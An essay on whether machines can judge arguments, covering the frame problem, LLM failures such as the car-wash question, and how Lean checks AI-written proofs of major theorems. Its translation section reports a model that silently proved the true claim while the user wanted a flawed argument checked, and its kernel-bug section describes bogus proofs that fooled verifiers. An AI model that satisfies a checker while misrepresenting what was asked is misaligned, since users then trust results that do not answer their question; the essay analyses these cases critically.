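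R2D1 fails because it has to examine each fact before it can ignore it. People clearly don't do this. Dennett points out that making a midnight snack depends on a great deal of knowledge that nobody consciously thinks about, such as that mayonnaise doesn't dissolve knives. Yet if you told him that the knife was too fragile to spread mayonnaise, he would change his plan at once. He considers the frame problem "everyone's problem, not just a problem for AI", since anyone who thinks brains are physical has to explain how brains solve it. In *Cognition in Context*, Wheeler (2008) similarly defines the problem as the difficulty of explaining how any "non-magical" system can be sensitive to what is relevant in context.

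Jerry Fodor thought the problem might defeat the theory that thinking is computation. In that theory, a program handles each thought according to the thought's form, as a calculator handles digits. But according to *Yes, it does*, a critique of Fodor's book *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way*, some features of a thought are "global", meaning that they depend on how the thought interacts with a larger set of thoughts. Relevance seems to be one of these features. The remark "the council went wildly over budget on the new library" is relevant to the street because of a belief about granite paving, not because of anything in its words, and almost any other belief might have made it relevant instead. So it seems that a program would have to check the remark against everything it believes to judge whether it is relevant.

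Fodor illustrated the difficulty by inventing the word "fridgeon", which describes any particle whenever his fridge is on. Switching on the fridge therefore changes a fact about every particle in the universe, and a sensible program has to ignore all of these changes without checking each one.

Sperber and Wilson (1996), in *Fodor's Frame Problem and Relevance Theory*, reply that people don't check everything either. Suppose you want to please Granny at dinner, and you remember that she likes Italian food and raves about a restaurant that specialises in osso buco. You buy veal shanks to make it, without recalling that she has said you can't find good veal any more. Her remark was relevant and in your memory, but you stopped thinking before you reached it.

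In Sperber and Wilson's theory, a piece of information is more relevant the more it changes your beliefs, and less relevant the more effort it takes to process. "You have won $500" is more relevant than a logically equivalent riddle involving the square root of 2207. Facts about fridgeons lead to no useful conclusions, so a mind that follows the easiest promising path will never consider them. Such a mind will sometimes stop too early, which Sperber and Wilson accept.

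Their reply seems right but incomplete. To judge as well as people do, a machine doesn't need to consider everything, because people don't. It does need to choose well what to consider, and it might even have an advantage in this. If thinking takes it less effort, it can follow up the remark about veal. But the easiest line of thought can also be the wrong one, as some recent tests of language models show.

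### Walking to the car wash

*Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* (Oka, 2025) gave 13 models a list of ten facts about a city. The facts included delayed trains, an apartment building that could collapse at any moment, and mimosa in bloom. The models had to decide which facts mattered for a walk to the library, then revise the route when a path closed. Several commercial models scored consistently high. But R2D1 could have passed this test too, because it has time to check ten facts before a bomb goes off. Oka had already done the hardest part by choosing ten facts from everything that is true of the city.

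A better test became popular in early 2026. You want to wash your car, and the car wash is 50 metres away. Should you walk or drive? You have to drive, because the car needs to be there. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) reproduces answers from Gemini and DeepSeek that recommend walking and give several reasons why driving such a short distance is inefficient. It attributes the mistake to "salience bias", in which the stated distance influences the answer more than the unstated need to bring the car.

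*The Model Says Walk* (2026) tested seven models more carefully. Six of them preferred walking in all six versions of the question, while the seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, preferred driving in every version. Across this question and two similar scenarios, the first six models together got 9 of 108 prompts right, and GPT-OSS-120B got 16 of 18.

The study also varied the distance and compared the car wash with a coffee shop. A model should favour walking to the coffee shop less as the distance grows, but distance shouldn't matter for the car wash. In all seven models, the preference for walking fell with distance in much the same way for both, and was simply lower for the car wash. So the models did respond to the need to have the car there, but they weighed it against the convenience of a short walk when it should have decided the answer. Someone who accepts the car-park reply because the car park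 is "only 400 metres away" makes a similar mistake.

The test measured which answer a model favoured before it had a chance to reason, and reasoning helps. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026), a prompt that made one model work through intermediate steps raised its success rate on the car-wash question from 0% to 85%. In a follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), the success rate with the same kind of prompt was 100% when the prompt was ten lines long, but fell to between 0% and 30% inside a 60-line prompt of the kind that companies use in real products. A council's evaluator would have a long prompt too, especially if it contained everyone's letters.

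These failures resemble R1's, in that the model overlooks something obvious and acts confidently. *ProRAC* (2025) traces language models' mistakes in reasoning about actions to the frame problem and two closely related problems, working out an action's indirect effects and listing everything the action requires. But no language model behaves like R2D1, which sat outside the room checking its whole store of knowledge for facts to ignore. According to the old argument, a program would have to do this or else have no sense of relevance at all. GPT-OSS-120B usually notices the unstated requirement, which is enough to refute the claim that no program can do so, even though the other six models didn't notice it.

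The problem that Dennett and Wheeler describe is still open, though, because they wanted an explanation of how this sensitivity to relevance works. Developers produced it by training, and can't yet explain it in detail or predict which seemingly straightforward question will make it fail.

### Relevance and living things

Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024), in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, argue that picking out what is relevant isn't computation. An algorithm works in a "small world", where someone has defined in advance what exists and what can happen. Organisms live in a "large world", where almost anything might matter. For example, water is like syrup to a paramecium, which drills its way through, but a thin fluid to a porpoise, so you can't tell which of its properties are relevant by studying the water alone.

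They argue that a program could not start searching a large world for the relevant features, because nobody can list all the candidates in advance and the relevant ones share no property it could look for. It could narrow the search with rules of thumb, but it would first have to recognise what kind of problem it faced, which already takes a judgement of relevance. If it treated the narrowing as a separate search problem, that search would also need narrowing, and so on without end.

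They also think that relevance requires goals. An organism has to keep itself alive, so things can be good or bad for it. In their view, a machine has no goals of its own, only the purposes people give it, so nothing can be relevant to the machine itself.

The endless search is Kant's regress. Jaeger and colleagues say that organisms escape it because of how they produce and maintain themselves. This may explain why organisms want anything, but it doesn't show that there is no other way out, and training on examples seems to be one. They would disagree, since they hold that an algorithm can solve only problems that its rules contain "explicitly or implicitly". That claim is very hard to test, because whenever a program solved an unfamiliar problem, they could say that its rules had contained the solution implicitly.

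The argument from goals doesn't carry over well to evaluating arguments. A juror should have no personal stake in a trial. The court supplies the charge, and what is relevant depends on that charge. Similarly, the council would supply the question about the street, and it wants the right verdict on the pharmacy objection whether or not the evaluator cares about pharmacies. Jaeger and colleagues allow that programs can mimic the process of finding what is relevant, and claim only that no program can capture all of it. But they don't identify any judgement that a program mimicking the process would have to get wrong, and a program that mimicked it well enough would have the ability in question.

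The cognitive scientist John Vervaeke, one of the paper's contributors, developed the theory of "relevance realization" on which it draws. In *Realize What Matters*, Theologitis, Light and colleagues (2026) have since turned that theory into a program called R3Con, which answers questions about large collections of documents. A language model first summarises what each document contributes to the question. It then rereads each document alongside its summaries of all the others, because a detail that looked irrelevant the first time may turn out to matter. Next it designs a table or other structure for the information and fills it in. It then works out the answer from the summaries and the structure.

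The researchers illustrate this by asking how many people Dracula killed on his way to England and while he was there. In Bram Stoker's novel, a newspaper reports an unidentified corpse lashed to a ship's wheel. In a separate document, the ship's log, the captain plans to tie his hands to the wheel. A reader has to connect the two to tell that the corpse is the captain's. R3Con found all 13 victims, while nine competing systems failed to attribute the deaths on the ship to Dracula. On two sets of test questions, R3Con beat the strongest competitor by 20 and 8.4 percentage points.

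Jaeger and colleagues could call this mimicry and point out that people supplied the question. But the newspaper report's relevance wasn't in the question or the report itself. The system found it by moving back and forth between documents, which is roughly what people do, according to the theory.

*Sense-Making Reconsidered* makes a similar point, though it belongs to the school of thought that ties cognition to living bodies. Language models show a competence that this school had long considered impossible for anything that isn't alive. Either they make sense of the world without a living body, or the competence doesn't require making sense of the world. The paper prefers the first answer. It also claims that language models have in practice overcome the problem of common-sense knowledge, which seems too generous given the car wash case. Either answer is enough for the council, because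 both allow a machine to have the competence without being alive.

### Redundancy as a problem in logic

A mathematical limit might seem more secure than a philosophical one, and for the redundancy judgement there is one. Let Γ stand for the other premises. Γ *entails* p if p is true in every possible situation in which all of Γ are true. Call p redundant if adding it to Γ doesn't let anyone deduce anything new. Then

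p is redundant given Γ exactly when Γ entails p.

If Γ entails p, then adding p doesn't rule out any situation that Γ allowed, so the same conclusions follow with or without it. Conversely, if p is redundant, then everything that follows from Γ and p together follows from Γ alone. That includes p itself, so Γ entails p.

How hard it is to check whether a remark is redundant depends on the logical language used. Propositional logic joins whole statements with "and", "or", "not" and "if". Suppose one resident writes "if the street closes, more people will walk", a second writes "if more people walk, shops will sell more", and a third writes "if the street closes, shops will sell more". The third remark is false only if the street closes and shops don't sell more. In that case, the second remark is false if more people walk, and the first is false if they don't. The third remark therefore can't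 be false when the first two are true, so it is redundant.

A program can always settle such questions by trying every combination of true and false. Three basic statements have 8 combinations, but 300 have about 2 × 10⁹⁰, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Modern programs take shortcuts and often solve much larger problems in seconds, but no known method is quick in every case.

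First-order logic adds "all" and "some", so it can express claims such as "every shop has some customers who drive". In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently proved that no program can decide every question of entailment in this language. In outline, for any computer program you can write premises Γ that describe how it runs and a statement p that it eventually stops, so that Γ entails p exactly when the program stops. A perfect redundancy detector could therefore tell which programs stop. But then someone could write a program that runs the detector on its own code and does the opposite of what the detector predicts, so a perfect redundancy detector can't exist.

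The limit applies only when p adds something new to Γ. If Γ entails p, there is a finite proof, and a program that tries all possible proofs in order will find it. Otherwise, the program may search forever without being able to report that no proof exists.

None of this should trouble the council. The theorem rules out a single program that is right about every possible case. It doesn't rule out a program that is right about every case anyone will ever send to a town hall, and it doesn't show that any particular case is beyond a program's reach. A program can also stop after an hour and report that it hasn't found an answer, as people do. No one has a step-by-step method for settling every case by hand either, because a program could follow the same steps.

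Entailment is also an imperfect model of the redundancy that people care about. If one resident writes that the car park is never full and another writes that it is always full on Saturdays, no possible situation makes both true. By the definition, the two letters then entail every statement, so every other letter is redundant. Euclid's theorems are also redundant by this definition, because they follow from his axioms, but nobody would cut them from the book. Conversely, the remark about walking pace doesn't strictly follow from the remark about people who stop at windows, but a reader can tell that it makes the same point. A machine that judges redundancy well would have to do something other than test for entailment, and Church and Turing's theorem doesn't rule that out.

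### The universality argument

Turing's work also supports the opposite conclusion. He described a universal machine, which can do the work of any other computing machine if someone gives it the right program. Ordinary computers are universal in this sense, apart from their limited memory. In 1985 David Deutsch extended the idea from computing machines to everything physical. The argument about judgement then goes like this:

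1. A brain is a finite physical system.
2. A universal computer with enough time and memory can simulate any finite physical system as accurately as we like.
3. An accurate enough simulation of a good judge's brain, given the same letters to read, would reach verdicts as good as the judge's.

So there is some program that judges as well as a person.

Step 2 is a conjecture about physics, and Jaeger and colleagues reject it. They argue that the theory of computation began as a description of people calculating by rote, and that treating the world itself as a computer confuses a model with the thing it describes. But the argument requires only that a computer can reproduce what the brain does, which could be true even if the brain isn't a computer. A simulated storm doesn't make anyone wet, but a verdict is more like the total of a column of figures, and a simulated accountant who adds up the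 column correctly produces the real total.

They also object that physical processes are generally not discrete, and are rarely deterministic in the way algorithms are. But a computer can approximate continuous quantities very closely, and can use random numbers to simulate random processes. Brains are noisy, so a judge whose verdicts depended on the hundredth decimal place of a voltage would in effect be deciding at random.

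The disagreement depends on whether a computer can calculate closely enough what the laws of physics imply for a brain. Jaeger and colleagues say their account requires no new forces or fundamental laws. If the existing laws are computable, a program that follows them step by step for a person's brain would pick out whatever that person picks out, even in situations nobody foresaw. Their argument therefore works only if living things contain a process that no computer can approximate well enough to get the judgements right, and nobody has demonstrated one.

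The universality argument has a large gap, because it doesn't help anyone find the program. Simulating a brain in full physical detail could take more computing power than people will ever have, and the argument gives no reason to think that language models are a shortcut. A perfect copy of a judge would also repeat the judge's mistakes. But the argument is still a good answer to anyone who claims to know that no machine could make these judgements. Kant's regress and the frame problem don't show that it's impossible either, since they apply to people as well as machines, and people judge arguments every day.

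### Would an AGI be a person?

Deutsch thinks that what makes someone a person is the ability to create new explanations, including the hard-to-vary ones he values most, whatever their mind is made of. He concludes that an AGI with this ability would be a person in the full sense. It would have ideas of its own, some of them bad. Nobody could program it to reach only correct verdicts, because that would require knowing the correct verdicts already. Deutsch has likened forcing such a being to obey to slavery.

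On this view, a council that handed its judging to an AGI would be hiring a new adviser. The adviser might be excellent, but it could still be wrong, and it could disagree with an equally clever AGI. The council would have replaced human judgement with someone else's, and would still need ways to find mistakes.

There are good reasons to doubt that an AGI would have to be a person. If AGI means the ability to do the full range of human intellectual work, a system could perhaps have it without wanting or feeling anything. Claude worked with Levent Alpöge on the Lean-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which surely took new ideas, but it's far from obvious that this makes Claude a person. Deutsch could answer that creating explanations in general takes more than creating proofs. But then he needs to describe intellectual work that only a person could do, and there are fewer candidates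 than there used to be. Jaeger and colleagues would deny that an AGI would be a person for a different reason, since they think only living things have goals of their own.

Deutsch's warning about fallibility applies whether or not the machine is a person, since things that aren't people, such as smoke alarms, are also fallible. Personhood would still matter, because an evaluator with interests of its own might bias its verdicts to serve them, and the council might owe it a say in what work it did.

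The phrase "another fallible judge" also leaves out some differences between an AGI and a human judge. An AGI might be wrong once in ten thousand cases where a person is wrong once in five. It would also be easy to copy, but a majority vote among copies that all make the same mistakes is no more accurate than a single copy. Eleven such copies of a program that is right 80% of the time would still be right only 80% of the time, whereas eleven people who are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently would reach the right majority verdict almost 99% of the time.

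## Has formal proof checking already removed human judgement from mathematics?

Mathematicians can check a formal proof with several programs written by different people, so a mistake in one need not recur in the others, as it would in copies of a single evaluator. Checking proofs this way relieves what the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls a "trust bottleneck", which exists because nobody can personally verify all the mathematics they rely on.

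Until recently, few mathematicians used formal proof checking because it took so long. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work (Hales, 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*). In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had written a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Mathematics should therefore be the field most likely to have already handed its judging over to machines.

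### How a proof assistant works

A theorem in Lean has a statement and a proof. This one formalises the last section's argument about walking and shop sales.

```
theorem shops (close walk sell : Prop)
    (h1 : close → walk) (h2 : walk → sell) : close → sell :=
  fun c => h2 (h1 c)
```

Everything before `:=` is the statement. It introduces three claims, assumes h1 ("if the street closes, more people walk") and h2 ("if more people walk, shops sell more"), and puts the conclusion after the last colon. The last line is the proof. Lean treats a proof of "if A then B" as a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. So it takes a proof c that the street closes, uses h1 to get a proof that more people walk, and then uses h2 to get a proof that shops sell more.

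A small program called the kernel decides whether Lean accepts this proof. It checks that each function receives the kind of input it requires. If you write `h1 (h2 c)` instead, the kernel rejects the proof, because `h2` needs a proof that more people walk and `c` is a proof of something else. The rest of Lean, and any AI that uses it, can search for proofs by unreliable methods, because a proof counts only if the kernel accepts it.

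The kernel checks only that the conclusion follows from the assumptions. It has no information about streets, so it would accept the same proof if h1 were false, or if someone replaced "close" with "the library went over budget".

People writing a long proof in Lean can put the word "sorry" where a step is missing. "Sorry" works as a proof of anything, so they can carry on and fill the gap later (Abramov, 2025, *The Math Is Haunted*). Lean can list every unproved assumption that a theorem depends on, including any remaining "sorry".

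Hardly anyone writes a formal proof from scratch. Mathlib, a shared library for Lean, contains nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions from more than 700 contributors, according to Hales. New proofs can cite any of these theorems and definitions.

### Four tests for the Riemann proof

Maier (2026) reports in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that Levent Alpöge published a four-page note but no paper when he released the proof on 20 November 2026. The proof's 17 million lines of Lean fill 175,187 files. According to Torres, Alpöge explained that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Reading one at a hundred pages a day would take nearly seven years.

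Eight days earlier, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had set out four tests for AI-written Lean code in a post on his blog Xena, *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Within about a day, the maintainers of Lean and Mathlib certified in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the Riemann proof passed all four.

| Buzzard's test | Who or what performed it |
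|---|---|
| Does the formal statement mean what mathematicians mean? | Experts in Lean and number theory |
| Does the code compile? | Lean, on computers belonging to dozens of people |
| Does the code prove that exact statement? | Two comparison programs |
| Does the proof exploit a bug in the kernel? | Lean's own kernel and several independent ones |

### Does the statement mean the right thing?

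Buzzard shows how easily people can misstate a theorem. Someone can write Fermat's Last Theorem in a couple of lines of Lean as the claim that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3. The code compiles, but the claim is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

The Riemann hypothesis is about the zeta function, ζ, which encodes the prime numbers. In words, Mathlib's version is:

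> For every complex number s, if ζ(s) = 0 and s is neither a negative even integer nor 1, then the real part of s is 1/2.

The zeta function is zero at −2, −4 and the other negative even numbers, so the statement would be false without that exclusion. The function has no value at 1, but Lean requires a function to have a value at every point, so Mathlib assigns one and the statement excludes that point.

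A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove does much more damage than one that makes it false, because nobody can prove a false statement unless the kernel has a bug. If someone had defined ζ so that it was never zero, the Riemann hypothesis would have a one-line proof that all the programs would accept, but mathematicians would have learned nothing about prime numbers.

Experts guard against this. David Loeffler and Michael Stoll described the formal statement in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), well before Alpöge's release, so nobody can have adjusted it to suit this proof. They also used their definitions to prove Dirichlet's theorem on primes in arithmetic progressions, which would have been unlikely to work if the definitions were badly wrong. In a joint statement, the Lean and Mathlib communities say that experts have "carefully vetted" Mathlib's version.

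The rest of the release, which also proves a generalised hypothesis about relatives of the zeta function called Dirichlet L-functions, has been vetted less thoroughly. According to Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines*, three of the statements about these functions were written for the release, not taken from Mathlib. Two of them would be false if "greater than 0" were changed to "at least 0", because some L-functions have a column of zeros with real part exactly 0. Rubinstein has published an explanation of why the statements express the intended claims, but readers have to judge that explanation too.

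The statement about the zeta function is also unusually short. Buzzard mentions a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, that needs over 10,000 lines of definitions beyond those in Mathlib. The company Axiom recently produced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetries. The meaning of its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard hasn't met anyone who claims to have checked them all carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is correct is that Axiom's system proved it.

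The proof is evidence against some mistakes in the definitions. If a mistake had left a group off the list, that group would be a counterexample and the theorem would be unprovable. But a definition loose enough to let in extra groups would make the theorem easier to prove, so the proof is no evidence against that kind of mistake.

### Compiling and comparing

Compiling code means having Lean process it from beginning to end. This requires no mathematical judgement, but it can take a very large computer. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13 million lines of Lean code on Fermat's Last Theorem, his machine quickly ran out of memory, and he refused to vouch for the proof until Anthropic lent him one with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

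Andrew Sutherland of MIT compiled all 175,187 modules of the Riemann proof without errors the day it was released. His *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) record that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, so their proofs contain no hidden "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof.

Code that compiles might still prove the wrong theorem. An author could redefine a term somewhere in 17 million lines of code so that the main theorem reads like the Riemann hypothesis but means something trivial. In OpenAI's October 2026 release of 722 mathematics papers, the gap between paper and code was often easy to see. Buzzard counts about 38 of 290 theorems whose Lean code doesn't state the paper's main result. One paper claims to prove a conjecture in algebra open since 1960, but its main Lean theorem is a narrower corollary. OpenAI never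 claimed that the code proved more than this, but a reader who saw only that the paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed it did.

For the Riemann proof, volunteers wrote a short file that contains the statement and imports nothing except Mathlib. Two independent programs then compared that statement with the one Alpöge's code proves and found that they matched exactly. People could in principle do this by tracing each definition, but programs are far more reliable.

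### Bugs in the kernel

Kernels are small, but they can have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known open problem about sequences of whole numbers, and Lean's kernel accepted it. Lean's creator explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) that the kernel failed to check one part of an unusual kind of definition, which made it possible to prove any statement. The proof also got past nanoda, the main independent kernel, because the copy in use was a week old and had an unrelated bug that let the proof through. The Lean team pushed a fix an hour after receiving the report.

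The security firm Trail of Bits found another such bug in every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1, and used it to make Lean accept a very short bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem (*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, 2026). The Riemann proof's code runs on version 4.33.1, so acceptance by that version's kernel alone would have been weaker evidence than usual.

This is why it helps to check a proof with several kernels. Sutherland's programs included nanoda, which accepted the whole proof in 28 minutes, and a newer kernel called con-leche, which accepted it in just over three. These kernels have different authors or designs, so a fake proof would have to exploit a bug in each. The Collatz case shows that this can happen, but it required an outdated copy of one kernel.

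Con-leche also comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false theorem. In *Riemann con leche* (2026), Breitner describes creating con-leche after AI models had become very good at finding bugs in kernels. Claude wrote both the program and the proof under his supervision. According to de Moura's *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026), the proof depends on Lean's official kernel, which checked it, and on the assumption that ordinary set theory is free of contradictions. Bugs in the software that runs con-leche could still cause errors, so Breitner used AI to translate it into another programming language, with a proof that the translation follows the same method.

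Claude helped to find the Riemann proof, wrote one of the programs that checked it, and ran some of the checks, since Sutherland and Rubinstein both worked with Claude Code. This conflict of interest matters much less than it would in most fields, because anyone can repeat the checks without Claude. Sutherland published the exported proof, and anyone whose computer has about 100 gigabytes of memory can check it with a kernel they choose or write themselves.

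The mathematician Benjamin Friedman writes in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) that believing a claim because Lean has verified it is "basically an appeal to authority". He is right about most believers, who have neither run the checks nor read Lean's kernel. But unlike with an expert's opinion, any doubter can rerun the checks, and a single reproducible failure would refute the verification.

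People therefore no longer need to judge whether a given proof establishes a given formal statement. Of Buzzard's tests, only the first still needs human judgement.

### Could an AGI vet the statement?

An AGI as good as the best experts could read 5,600 lines of definitions and decide whether they describe the right groups, since people can, and it would probably be more patient. It is harder to say what grounds people would have for trusting its decision, because no kernel can check what a statement is supposed to mean. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* states that Lean can't establish whether a theorem is "the intended statement".

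An AGI could do a lot to make the experts' job smaller. The zeta function is a good example. For any s with real part greater than 1,

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

By a standard theorem, only one function agrees with this sum there and is differentiable at every complex number except 1. So if Lean has checked that Mathlib's function has these two properties, it is the zeta function, and nobody has to read how Mathlib constructs it. An AGI could look for similarly short descriptions of the groups in Axiom's theorem or the objects in the Hodge conjecture, and prove that the long definitions match them.

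Someone would still have to read the short descriptions and recognise them. The AGI could vet those as well, but then only other AIs would be checking its verdict. Several systems could each write their own formal statement, and Lean could check proofs that all the versions are equivalent. This would catch most slips, but not a misunderstanding that all the systems shared, perhaps because they had learned from the same textbooks.

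People also can't drop out of this step completely, because "the Riemann hypothesis" means what mathematicians use it to mean. If an AGI says that a line of Lean expresses the hypothesis, its claim is partly about how mathematicians use the term, and the evidence for that is what they write and accept. An AGI might well know this evidence better than any one mathematician does. But Mathlib's statement is so short that thousands of people can check the claim themselves in an afternoon, and it would be odd to give up that check to save so little work.

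### When AI translates a written proof

Present AI systems are much less reliable at this than a perfect vetter would be. In spring 2026 Meta announced that AI had translated large parts of 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, and Hales lists the project as a milestone. But Lean experts soon found serious errors. Meta claimed it had formalised 56% of the target statements in one book, but a reader, Jack McCarthy, couldn't find any formalised statement without a fatal error. The code compiled, but Meta had relied mainly on other AIs to check that the translations were faithful.

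That account comes from Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, who argue that a successful Lean check may tell us nothing about the written proof it accompanies. Their simplest example is this claim:

x³ − x² − x + 1 ≥ 0 whenever x ≥ −1

They gave GPT-6 Astra a bad proof of it that relies on the expression being equal to (x − 1)(x + 1)² and both factors being non-negative. The factorisation is wrong, because at x = 0 the expression is 1 and the product is −1. (The correct factorisation is (x + 1)(x − 1)², which is never negative when x ≥ −1.) When they asked the model to write the argument in Lean, it returned a correct proof with the correct factors, and Lean accepted it.

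The model had checked whether the claim was true, but the user wanted to know whether the argument worked. This is a failure of the answer judgement, and the usual way of running such systems encourages it. The AI keeps revising its code until Lean accepts it, and Lean has no access to the written proof. If the written proof is wrong, the AI can succeed only by proving the theorem another way.

Bastounis and colleagues found the same thing in a far more important case. In September, OpenAI announced a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can "blow up" in finite time, and released a long paper with Lean code. One lemma in the paper controls the first m derivatives of a function by using m + 4 derivatives of another. The corresponding Lean theorem needs m + 5, so it is weaker. Both proofs use one extra derivative to handle a division by small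 numbers. To make an infinite sum converge, the paper then uses three more, while the Lean proof uses four more.

A second, deeper mismatch is in the bound on a term involving pressure. The paper bounds this term by a formula with one measure of the fluid's velocity. The Lean bound also includes a measure of how sharply the velocity varies, and the Lean proof reaches it by different steps. Neither bound simply follows from the other.

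These examples show that the Lean code doesn't certify the paper line by line. They don't show that the paper is wrong, and Bastounis and colleagues say they make no claim about that. Three derivatives are enough to make the sum converge, so the paper's stronger lemma looks fine. Someone who only wants to know whether the final theorem is true can ignore both mismatches, since Lean has checked a complete proof of it. The mismatches matter to someone who wants to reuse a lemma or learn the method from the paper, because no program has checked its text. They also matter to referees, who might otherwise approve the paper without close scrutiny.

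GPT-6 Astra reported each of the two mismatches in about three minutes, but the prompts had already directed it to the lemma and the bound and included the user's suspicion of a mistranslation. The results suggest that AI could help a great deal in finding such mismatches, at least when it is given this guidance.

### A theorem about translation

Bastounis and colleagues also give a mathematical argument, which they summarise by saying that faithful translation is harder than any computational problem. Suppose a textbook gives a polynomial equation with a number n and at least nine unknowns. The book defines N as the smallest n for which the equation has no solution in natural numbers, defines r as 1/(N + 1), and notes that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

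The algebra is trivial, but the remark makes sense only if N exists. For example, with two unknowns, the equation x + y = n has a solution for every n (take x = n and y = 0), so there is no smallest n without one, and r is undefined. An AI could still translate the passage using Mathlib's standard operation for the smallest member of a set, which returns 0 when the set is empty. That makes r equal to 1, and Lean accepts the translation, which is a true statement about a number that the textbook left undefined.

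The theorem is that no program can decide, for every equation of this kind, whether N exists, even with a hypothetical device that could tell which programs eventually stop. Testing cases one at a time might never settle the question, because you would have to rule out infinitely many combinations of the unknowns to confirm that a particular n has no solution, and find a solution for each of infinitely many values of n to confirm that N doesn't exist. Bastounis and colleagues add more layers of "for some number" and "for every number" to construct passages that stronger and stronger hypothetical devices still can't decide, without limit.

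The proof assumes a translator that is never wrong and always either translates the text faithfully or declares that it can't be translated. A translator can be useful without meeting that standard, just as a judge of redundancy can be useful without settling every question of entailment. If the translator can't tell whether N exists, it could translate the remark as "if N exists, then (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1", which changes the text slightly but is what a careful editor would ask the author to write.

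Like Church and Turing's theorem, this one limits people as much as programs, and it doesn't show that any real paper is hard to translate. Bastounis and colleagues call the design of trustworthy translators an open problem and promise further work on it, so presumably they don't think they have ruled them out. The failures at Meta are a better reason for caution than the theorem. Neither affects the Riemann proof, because it had no written version for the Lean code to misrepresent.

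### A proof that people wrote

By coincidence, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted another proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis on the same day, a 940-page draft that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Vakil had planned to wait another year before posting it, and the mathematician Brian Conrad had already been reading the draft for months. About eight hours later, Torres reports, Vakil added that several people had written to him about problems they had found in the proof with the help of AI models.

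Almost any number theorist could start reading Masullo's draft, but after months of expert attention nobody could vouch for it. The Lean and Mathlib communities had "full confidence" in Alpöge's proof within a day, although nobody had read it through.

The AI models were useful in both cases but did different jobs. A model that reads a written proof produces an opinion, and the tests of LLM grading showed that some of the errors such models report aren't errors. So a person has to check the page and decide whether the gap is real and, if it is, whether Masullo can repair it. Vakil's note doesn't settle either point. Eight hours is still remarkably fast for a draft of that length, and authors will probably run such checks before they circulate a proof. A check that found no errors would be encouraging, but it wouldn't guarantee that the proof was correct.

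### What a kernel doesn't assess

A kernel would accept a proof that 2 = 2 as readily as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. According to Friedman, OpenAI's models took an average of three hours to produce each result the company released in October. Even if all 722 papers passed Buzzard's tests, somebody would have to decide which were worth reading. Buzzard has led a project to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem since 2024. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports his view that we learn nothing about mathematics from Claude's version. Mathematicians already knew the theorem was true and had a readable proof.

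Kernels don't check whether any part of a proof is redundant either. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that Claude proved 30,300 theorems on the way to Fermat's and used 29,500 of them. A simple program can find the other 800 by tracing which results the final proof cites. Finding lemmas that a proof cites but doesn't need is much harder. The Riemann proof turned out to be full of these, or something similar. Five days after its release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again using Claude, published a rewritten proof of the same theorems. Rubinstein puts it at about 300,000 lines in a readable edition and 76,000 in a compact one. The readable edition is less than 2% as long as the original. Lean's kernel accepted both the original and the compact edition, so people and an AI model had to work out what to cut.

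A kernel's acceptance of a proof also doesn't explain why the theorem is true, and Rubinstein's guide to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis is far from complete. The guide deduces the Riemann hypothesis from an inequality about a weighted sum over powers of primes. It then reduces the inequality to thirteen further hypotheses but doesn't prove any of them outright, although programs have checked every step of the argument in Lean.

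## How could people check an evaluator that is better than they are?

A kernel can check a proof of the Riemann hypothesis even if it is bad at finding proofs, but no such program exists for checking residents' letters. Suppose the town council bought an evaluator that judged arguments better than any councillor, and it ruled that the car-park reply fails. If councillors judged the reply themselves and disagreed, they would probably be the ones who were wrong. But people often have good reason to rely on doctors and engineers who know more than they do, so there may be ways to check an evaluator without matching its ability.

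### The novice and two experts

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a layperson could reasonably choose between two experts who contradict each other. The problem goes back to Plato, whose Socrates wondered whether someone who isn't a doctor can tell a real doctor from a pretender. Goldman's answer is that the novice doesn't need to share an expert's reasons. It is enough to have reasons for thinking that the expert has good ones. He lists five places to look for them:

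- the arguments the experts give, and how they answer each other
- how many other experts agree with each of them
- what people who can assess experts think of them, including their credentials
- their interests and biases
- their track records

A novice who can't follow two experts' arguments can still notice whether each expert answers the other's points. If one has a rebuttal to every point and the other leaves most points unanswered, Goldman counts that as a sign that the first has greater expertise, though not a conclusive one. He warns that skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can seem better informed than they are. The sign is much weaker for machines, because a language model can produce a fluent reply to any objection in seconds. The council would see that the evaluator always had an answer, but would still have to judge whether any of the answers worked.

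Credentials such as exam results are also weaker evidence of a model's abilities than of a person's, because a model can have one ability but lack others that usually accompany it in people.

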